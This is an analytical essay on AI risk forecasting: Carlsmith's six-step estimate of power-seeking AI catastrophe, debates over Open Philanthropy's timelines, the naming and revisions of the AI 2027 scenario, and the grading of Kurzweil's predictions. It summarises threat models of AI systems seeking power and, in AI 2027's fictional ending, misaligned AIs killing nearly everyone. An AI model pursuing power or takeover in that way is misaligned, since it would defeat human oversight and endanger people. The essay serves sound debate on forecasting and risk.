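Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six claims. *AI Probability Trees* lists the probability he gave to each, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

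- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand how to gain power (65%).
- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems people use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
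- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to 5.1%.

Yudkowsky called this a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". The fallacy is to split an outcome into so many steps that it looks unlikely, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Multiplying the probabilities can expose overconfidence, but it can also understate the odds. If six steps each deserve 90%, the outcome has a 53% chance, but a forecaster who modestly gives each step 70% will get 12%. Goertzel weakened the Singularity Institute's argument with the same arithmetic when he broke it into four claims.

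Carlsmith knew about this trap and added an appendix to guard against it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah filled in the six numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. So the figure wasn't peculiar to Carlsmith, although he and Shah could easily share a bias.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is also less reassuring than it seems when quoted alone. It covers only one kind of AI disaster, only until 2070, and it factors in a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant AI systems by then. If someone can, the risk is about 8% by his numbers. He called the danger "disturbingly substantive" and thought that many people alive today, himself included, might live to see it. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

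### Whether the figures controlled the money

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people who expected AGI within thirty years or put the risk of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to promote their views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level staff. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the outlook that would decide whether his institute got a grant.

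The best evidence against him is about funding. Karnofsky, the charity evaluator who had rejected the Singularity Institute in 2012, later oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. In 2016 he wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and that he would not have made the subject such a high priority without this belief. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* cited this essay and argued that a funder that assumed AI was thirty years away would have made very different grants.

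Karnofsky replied that in 2021 he had given transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his old forecasts might count as bad. But between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. In his view, a good investor can make sound trades without working out the full range of future prices. He also thought that following people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, since many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy.

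This is a strong reply, because a median is a poor guide to what someone should prepare for. A person can expect AGI in 2060 and still spend most of a budget preparing for the chance that it comes in 2030, especially if early action helps most in that case. A researcher who had once worked at CHAI, an alignment centre that Open Philanthropy funded, said that people usually chose technical projects this way. The researcher also recalled asking someone at the foundation for an opinion and getting no answer, because staff did not want grantees to copy their beliefs.

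Yudkowsky thought that a funder who says AI is probably far off, but offers money just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed both the choice of whom to fund and researchers' sense of what their funder wanted to hear, but admitted he could not say how much each contributed.

The evidence about publicity is more mixed. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy did publish a model by Tom Davidson that moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. An engineer who had worked on it said that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021, which disproves the suspicion that ChatGPT prompted it, though outsiders could not read the report until it was published. Cotra had publicly moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In August of that year, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds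 of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

Karnofsky, a leader of the foundation, publicly called estimates below 10% unreasonable three months before ChatGPT, which comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's test on risk. Yudkowsky replied that this was still not a helpful thing to say on a sinking ship. His objection had shifted from the foundation's promotion of low estimates to its failure to sound the alarm.

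Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford held up less well. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had asked eight people, most of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, to draw their forecasts for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle forecast was 2034, seventeen years ahead. Ord's estimate of the risk was 10%, which Yudkowsky would still consider far too low. William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said his own timelines had been wrong but should not be taken for Oxford's.

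### Private fears and public figures

Several of these defences support a different complaint, that the figures outsiders saw were less alarming than what many insiders thought. This would follow if Oxford researchers expected AGI by 2034 and if, as one commenter believed, most staff working on AI grants thought Carlsmith's estimate too low.

One participant described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers or worked with closely. The hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would ignore their warnings about danger and conclude that AI was important enough to build. The account is anonymous and names nobody, but the reasoning is plausible, and it has little to do with wanting to look respectable. Another participant wished that people in the hosts' position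 would publish a hash of their beliefs, a short code that conceals what they wrote but lets them prove it later.

Concern for respectability may have affected grants. A commenter had heard that academics told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI's people were cranks, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. According to the same commenter, the foundation wrote in its published explanation of a grant to MIRI that it could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest figure partly for the signal this would send. If so, the foundation considered how its support would look as well as whether MIRI was right.

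A comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had already complained about this sort of caution, saying that effective altruists had a record of "low-balling" AI risk in public. It cited Karnofsky's 2016 figure of "at least 10%". A lower bound is easy to defend, but it doesn't tell readers how high the writer thinks the number might be, and most people will remember this one as 10%.

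In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made the accusation much harsher in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that people who privately wanted to stop the race to AGI, but publicly backed milder measures because these seemed more acceptable, were deceiving the public. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI committed to saying bluntly that governments should shut down the development of the most advanced AI.

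How blunt a sentence should be depends on what the speaker believes. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who had left the Singularity Institute and joined Open Philanthropy, compared three versions of a warning about superintelligence. Yudkowsky's is "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds "under anything like current conditions" and "probably". Many effective altruists prefer to say that the outcome is hard to predict but that the chance of disaster is worryingly high. Yudkowsky attributed this third version largely to worries about what one can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser, speaking only for himself, said that his reasoning since 2010 had led him to something like the second.

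So at least one senior person at Open Philanthropy had thought for years that the default outcome was probably fatal. This supports the call for candour, but someone who is truly unsure would be overclaiming by using Yudkowsky's words. Leahy and Alfour described the fault of saying less than one believes. Carlsmith did not commit it, because he published his number, his reasons and his later change of mind.

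### Whether bolder voices would have done better

Yudkowsky's complaint assumes that his own warning was more accurate. A commenter tried to check this against the dates he had implied. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan ends at the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he suggested that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which they would start around September 2028. The commenter admitted that both remarks were half joking, but thought it fair to treat 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median for AI killing everyone, because otherwise people who make jokes would escape the scrutiny given to people who write long reports.

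The commenter guessed that Cotra's equivalent date, for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself, would have been about 2056. The commenter would call Yudkowsky the better forecaster if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra the better one if it arrives later. That cutoff is generous to Cotra, since the midpoint between her date and Yudkowsky's is about 2042. The commenter put the chance of arrival by 2037 at roughly 55%, which gave Yudkowsky only a slight lead.

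Yudkowsky replied that he had never offered a rival date. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and had called her timelines too long only because people insisted that he say in which direction she was wrong. He wrote that it was better to say "I don't know" than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". This is consistent with his general dislike of dates, and in the same discussion he criticized the title *AI 2027* for sacrificing credibility. But someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive must allow some chance that it takes until 2050, which is hard to reconcile with calling a forecast of 2050 absurd.

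The ship comparison also depends on what the passengers would have done if the person in the suit had kept quiet. Yudkowsky guessed that Open Philanthropy imagined even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without it. He was not convinced, and thought that only ChatGPT had broken the deadlock. But to some people, Cotra's date of 2050 sounded alarming rather than cautious. One reader who had thought AI was "a nothingburger" remembered finding her forecast ludicrously optimistic. Karnofsky's popular summary of her method, *Forecasting transformative AI*, stressed that nearly every version of it made transformative AI likely this century, which would have been news to most of the public.

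Cotra's work also helped to produce forecasts with much earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed the numbers he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He says that his work builds on hers. Yudkowsky thought this proved his point, because a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 lets people choose their date first and find the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that playing with the model had changed his own intuitions. If he is right, the respectable report made it easier for someone to argue for short timelines.

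### Matthews takes back his criticism

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but most people there wanted to talk about AI. He warned in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), Matthews wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

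He blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were so important, respectable institutions would be reacting. Computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists had, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Since none of this was happening, he concluded that the small group of worried people was probably mistaken. He now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or had little reason to try to predict anything.

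The other habit was a prejudice against anything that sounded like "futurism". Matthews saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but believing in a machine that could outwit people took too many leaps of imagination for him. In 2015 the case for worrying about such a machine had to rest mostly on abstract reasoning, and he treated that as a reason to ignore the case.

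His retraction is narrower than its title suggests. He credits the AI people with taking the possibility seriously, but does not say that he should have adopted their exact views in 2015, since they disagreed with one another and still do. He still thinks this kind of speculation is risky, and cites the Extropians' record as a case of it going badly wrong. He remains extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but would no longer dismiss them without listening.

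Matthews now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he has an interest in the reputation of the people he praises. He picks out three people he met in 2015 who became influential, so we learn little about how many others made similar bets and failed. His essay is good evidence that an intelligent outsider can go wrong by waiting for respectable institutions to speak, but much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's attack on careful insiders. Cotra herself is one of two forecasters whose judgement on AI Matthews says he trusts a lot.

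Some readers of the EA Forum version of *The AI people have been right a lot* thought that he had conceded too much. One argued that being right about AI progress does not show that the safety movement achieved anything, because films such as *The Terminator* had already made dangerous machines familiar and companies would want to understand and control their products anyway. Another suggested that the early warnings might have done harm by helping to start the race, since they made future leaders of AI companies obsessed with the technology and brought DeepMind's founders together. The hosts of the confidential 2018 talk had feared much the same effect.

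## Whether advocates simplified knowingly, from the 1990s to AI 2027

Someone who misreads the evidence and someone who slants it to win support may publish the same wrong date. Telling them apart requires comparing what they published with what they privately believed, and very little of the early advocates' private thinking is on record. The next best evidence is what they were willing to risk on their forecasts and what they earned from them. The evidence is much better for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, because its authors discussed the title in public and kept a history of their own forecasts.

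### What the advocates risked

In 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky helped to found an institute to build the machine he was predicting. People seldom plan their careers around a forecast they don't believe, so his choice is evidence that he believed his. But a person whose career depends on a forecast has a reason to keep believing it, so the choice is weaker evidence of what he or anyone else thought twenty years later.

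Two of his early texts do look as if he traded accuracy for persuasion. His popular essay of 1999 gave 2010 as the latest date for molecular nanotechnology, but a few months later his strategy document spread the probability over dates as late as 2020. He probably wrote the essay loosely and thought harder about the dates when he had to plan around them. He could have meant the alarming version for newcomers and the careful one for colleagues, but that is less likely because he put both online for anyone to read.

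To discourage loose talk, Hanson proposed betting markets on disputed scientific claims around 1990, which he called "idea futures". A bank would sell a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if the claim is true and the other pays $1 if it is false, so the bank always pays out what it took in. People can then trade the coupons separately. If the "true" coupon sells for 30 cents, the traders as a group are giving the claim about a 30% chance. A scientist who tells reporters the chance is 90% should expect to make 60 cents on every coupon, and if the scientist won't buy any, the reporters can ask why.

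The scheme works badly for the advocates' main claims. Unless the bank pays interest on the stakes, a coupon that pays $1 in thirty years is worth only about 23 cents today at 5% interest, even if the claim is certain. Nobody would pay anything for a coupon that pays out only if AI has killed everyone. Hanson's proposal shows that at least one of the Extropians cared a good deal about accuracy, but he was a sceptic, so it is not evidence that the bolder forecasters wanted to be tested.

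Two of those forecasters did make bets. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Three judges each spend two hours questioning the computer and two hours questioning each of three human volunteers, all by text. Turing had imagined five minutes of questions. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must do at least as well as two of the volunteers when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

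Kurzweil agreed to a demanding test of his prediction when he could have kept it vague, which counts in his favour. The money is less impressive, because the whole stake would not have paid for one place on the longer of the two courses he was helping to sell a few years later.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is good evidence that he was willing to be publicly wrong by a fixed date, but it is almost no evidence of how likely he thought doom was. They agreed the bet in January 2017, and it has about three years left to run. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and if the world survives, Yudkowsky has to pay back double that, adjusted for inflation. If we ignore interest, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But money that doubles in thirteen years grows by about 5.5% a year, which is roughly what an investor in shares might hope for after inflation. So someone who thought the world was perfectly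 safe could have taken Yudkowsky's side, put the money in an index fund and expected to lose very little.

### What the claims earned

Kurzweil had a business to protect. He founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and in 2010 it charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for ten weeks of graduate study. He also earned large speaking fees and wrote best-selling books. Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, observed that all of this depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision. Kurzweil said he had begun studying trends because so many technology businesses failed through bad timing rather than bad products. His dates were therefore a large part of what his customers were paying for, and vaguer forecasts would have been harder to sell.

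IEEE Spectrum gives an example of a bold claim by Kurzweil that he could later defend as a mild one. In 2005 he told the TED conference that computers would disappear by 2010, and that devices would write images directly onto people's retinas. He was wrong in the sense the audience probably understood. If he meant only that computing would spread into phones and other small devices, this had already happened by then, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones dated from 2002.

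Kurzweil clearly knew which claims he could defend. The best evidence is in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he wrote in his own voice only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere in the book, an imaginary interviewer from the future tells him that this was an understatement, because such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that it was "just not a prediction I was willing to make". Rennie called this having it both ways. Kurzweil did put the larger claim in front of readers, but he did so openly, and a careful reader could see exactly where his own prediction stopped.

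The Singularity Institute made a memorable claim of its own to potential donors. At its 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon of the institute estimated that $100 of funding would save something like 800 lives, or eight lives for each dollar. To get such a figure, one multiplies the number of lives at stake by how much a dollar reduces the chance of losing them:

lives saved per dollar = people alive × fall in the risk of extinction per dollar

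About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009. If we count only them, eight lives for a dollar means that each dollar reduces the risk by about one part in a billion, and a million dollars reduces it by about a tenth of a percentage point. The institute's budget that year was roughly $540,000, so by this reckoning it was saving more than four million lives a year.

Nobody had data on how much a dollar reduced the risk. The true figure could have been a thousand times smaller than eight lives per dollar, or negative if the institute's work brought dangerous AI closer. Salamon was open about this and called the estimate "a back of the envelope calculation" in the title of the talk, but donors remember the figure more than the label.

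In all these cases, the advocates seem to have believed the claims they stood to gain from, so their bets and income can't show how much they exaggerated on purpose.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He was already known as a forecaster for his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted, among other things, American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step. The new group set out to write a sequel to that post.

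*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story told in short instalments about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 the company's AIs come close to doing all of its programming. They speed up the research that produces better AIs, and within about a year OpenBrain has a superintelligence. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing, and misaligned AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and seems to get its AIs under control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than a hundred people, and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

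Kokotajlo and his co-authors began drafting AI 2027 in early 2024, when his median date for AGI was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author and highly ranked forecaster, had a median of 2031. The published story kept its original dates.

Scott Alexander explained the choice of year in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The year 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, his single most likely year, and it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly than in the story.

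Lifland gave a similar account in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. He also acknowledged that the group had chosen to write a story partly for its effect on readers, because a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument. They wrote the happier ending partly so that people would not overestimate how confident they were of disaster.

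A detailed story is bound to be wrong somewhere, and Lifland said the group wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They thought the particular goals they gave their fictional AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Even choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland's example was a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thought the group had probably included too few strange events, although critics would have seized on each one.

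The group also chose the title with some care, as Kokotajlo described in December 2025 in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy. At first he remembered arguing for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. Then he checked a survey in which the authors had ranked the options, and found that he had put *What 2027 Looks Like* first, *Crunchtime 2027* second and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. By the time of the survey, earlier discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". With hindsight he thought that only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*, though even that option came with the web address superintelligence2027.com.

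The AI 2027 authors knew that most of them expected AGI later than 2027, and they discussed whether to put the year in the title before doing so. They disclosed their medians in the launch post, in a footnote on the scenario's front page and in several interviews, but most people who have heard of the scenario have not read its footnotes. The authors waited until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, to add a note to the introduction saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their most likely year.

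### Whether the title was worth it

Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had shaken his head at the title "AI 2027", which he thought was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He believed AI 2027 had gained some short-term attention "at the expense of more cooperative actors". If 2027 passes without the predicted events, people may stop listening to everyone who warns about AI, including those who never named a date. Kurzweil's confidence had once hurt people who disagreed with him in much the same way.

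Yudkowsky had not told them this at the time because he expected it to make no difference. Kokotajlo answered that they had interviewed him early in the project for advice and would probably have changed the title if he had objected.

Other commenters defended the title. One thought that the alternatives would have drawn less attention, and that a title about superintelligence would have been misleading because only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe one. He or she expected AGI later than 2027 but still guessed that the title had done more good than harm, as long as readers understood the dangers. Another argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, so that everyone can see when they are wrong.

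A third commenter thought the exact year would hardly matter. In this view, nobody will hold the title against the authors if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if AI still looks like an ordinary technology, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have spared them criticism. I doubt the second claim, since two extra years could easily decide whether a forecast looks early or foolish.

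Nobody can say how much the title contributed to the scenario's success, because the authors never tried the same story under a different name. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Alexander had rewritten the whole text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thought this was probably a very large part of why the scenario did well.

In another LessWrong thread in 2025, a reader asked whether AI 2027 reflected an honest belief that AGI was so close or was meant to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." His earlier statements support this. He had given 2027 as his median since December 2022, more than a year before the first draft. In February 2024 he said he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%.

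The reader still argued that most people cannot make sense of a 10% chance of catastrophe, and assume either that it won't happen or that it will. A vivid story about one possible year would therefore lead them to expect that year, whatever caveats were in the notes. If this is right, a sincere author can still mislead the public by accurately describing an unlikely future.

### How 2027 became 2034

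In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group released a new forecasting model at the end of December. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is a typical example. According to the article, the authors had named 2027 as the year of fully autonomous coding, now expected it in the early 2030s, and had set 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The reporter mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some authors had longer timelines, but the headline and the comparison made it seem that a prediction had slipped by years.

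AI Futures Project replied on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which listed the reporters' mistakes. Some had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. Several had compared the old mode with new dates based on medians, which would be later even if nobody had changed their mind. They had also attributed the model's dates to Kokotajlo, although the website was displaying results based on Lifland's more cautious assumptions. The post included both men's past medians for AGI, which give a fairer comparison. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April.

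| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, not seven. The table also gives reason not to take any of these dates too seriously. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2031 in about four years. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, judging by the odds he gave at the time, and 2027 by the end of 2022.

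The AI 2027 team accepted some of the blame for the confusion, since they had not displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. A reader had already urged them to rename the scenario, because many people would remember only the title. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought renaming was an inefficient way to repeat something they had been saying from the start. He hoped to publish further scenarios set in other years instead.

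In October 2026, after the mistake had been corrected, Voss (2026) still reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both dates were wrong, and by October he had spent half a year moving his forecasts earlier.

### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction, they calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast.

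The results varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so only about a fifth of the expected gain had occurred. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Combining the categories, the authors estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

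The story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65% of that pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, and the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they put the leap later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A critic pointed out that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. On the measure that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. They replied that this was largely because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. They also found a mistake in the graph published with the scenario that showed the length of programming tasks AIs can complete. Real progress was slightly ahead of the forecast they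 had meant to draw but a third slower than the published curve.

These admissions are fairly strong evidence of good faith, because forecasters who cared only about publicity would not have published a spreadsheet of their own misses. But good faith doesn't remove every bias, and the authors chose both the predictions and the method of combining them.

### Back towards 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

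Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a programming task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that an AI can usually complete. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of these tasks was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was every four. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he relaxed his definition of an automated coder. The system would still have to succeed 80% of the time, but on tasks that take a person one year instead of three. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate.

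By August the AI Futures Project had added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The simplest version of the first uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working alone. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

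All three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Yudkowsky had complained that people choose a date first and find the numbers afterwards, and the group admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when they chose the inputs. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before settling his numbers.

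They also re-examined *AI 2027* and concluded that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. In the story, China's government also brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of this.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on companies developing AI as fast as was technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters had not made this clear before, though some had already been assuming it. The condition is sensible, but it makes the forecasts harder to test. If governments step in and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met, just as de Grey can say that nobody funded his research.

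In July the group had published *AI 2040*, another scenario with a year in its title. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Like the years on Yudkowsky's T-shirts, 2040 was a target, although he had wanted to hurry. Someone who knew only the two titles could reasonably have thought that the group had postponed its forecast by thirteen years.

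A much larger revision followed in early November, when METR reported on its investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. Cotra, whose median for transformative AI had once been 2050, now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration was self-reinforcing.

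Five days after the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without it. Their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

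They gave this post the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Once again the year was in the headline and the conditions were further down. The forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause, which would make the headline false if people listened to them. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made mistakes in the modelling, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

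In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible, and said that a plan that fails if superintelligence takes longer is a bad plan. He also thought many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. He wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important". That may be true for someone who can judge the METR report themselves, but most people have to decide whom to believe, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check.

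## How accurate the dated predictions proved

People have checked Kurzweil's predictions more thoroughly than any other early advocate's, because he made so many for particular years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two years have passed. Estimates of how many of the 2009 predictions came true range from 30% to 94%. The scorers all worked from the same book, so it helps to understand why their estimates differ so much before judging other advocates.

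### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. By his own count, 89 were "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three were partly correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he said was a joke, was wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94%.

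He had not published the analysis behind these figures when IEEE Spectrum examined them at the end of that year, so it was hard to tell how he had counted his predictions of self-driving cars on intelligent highways and of an American economy that would grow continuously until 2019.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers marked each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They allowed two years' grace, so anything that had come true by 2011 counted. Armstrong also asked them to consider whether a prediction would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the method.

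Nine volunteers made 531 judgements. Of these, 228 (43%) were "true" or "weakly true", 245 (46%) were "false" or "weakly false", and the remaining 58 were undecided. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the judgements, but averaging the nine volunteers' scores barely changed the result.

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% of the predictions true to some degree and 57% false. These ratings are weaker evidence because nobody randomised the order or kept the assessors from knowing what others had said.

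The nine volunteers' result impressed Armstrong. Many of the predictions were specific, and a person guessing at random would have done far worse. A fairer test would compare Kurzweil with other well-informed people in 1999, since nobody guesses at random. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered going through Kurzweil's book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy.

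Kurzweil's opinion of his own record worried Armstrong and colleagues more than the record itself. He scored 43% but believed he had scored 94%, which meant he was not learning from his mistakes. They concluded that people should pay more attention to Kurzweil's model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, than to his judgement about what will follow from it.

### Why the scores differ

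John Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes "that they border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil had said that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. When Anissimov questioned this, Kurzweil answered that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were. However, a 2008 market survey projected that by 2015 they would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the chip market.

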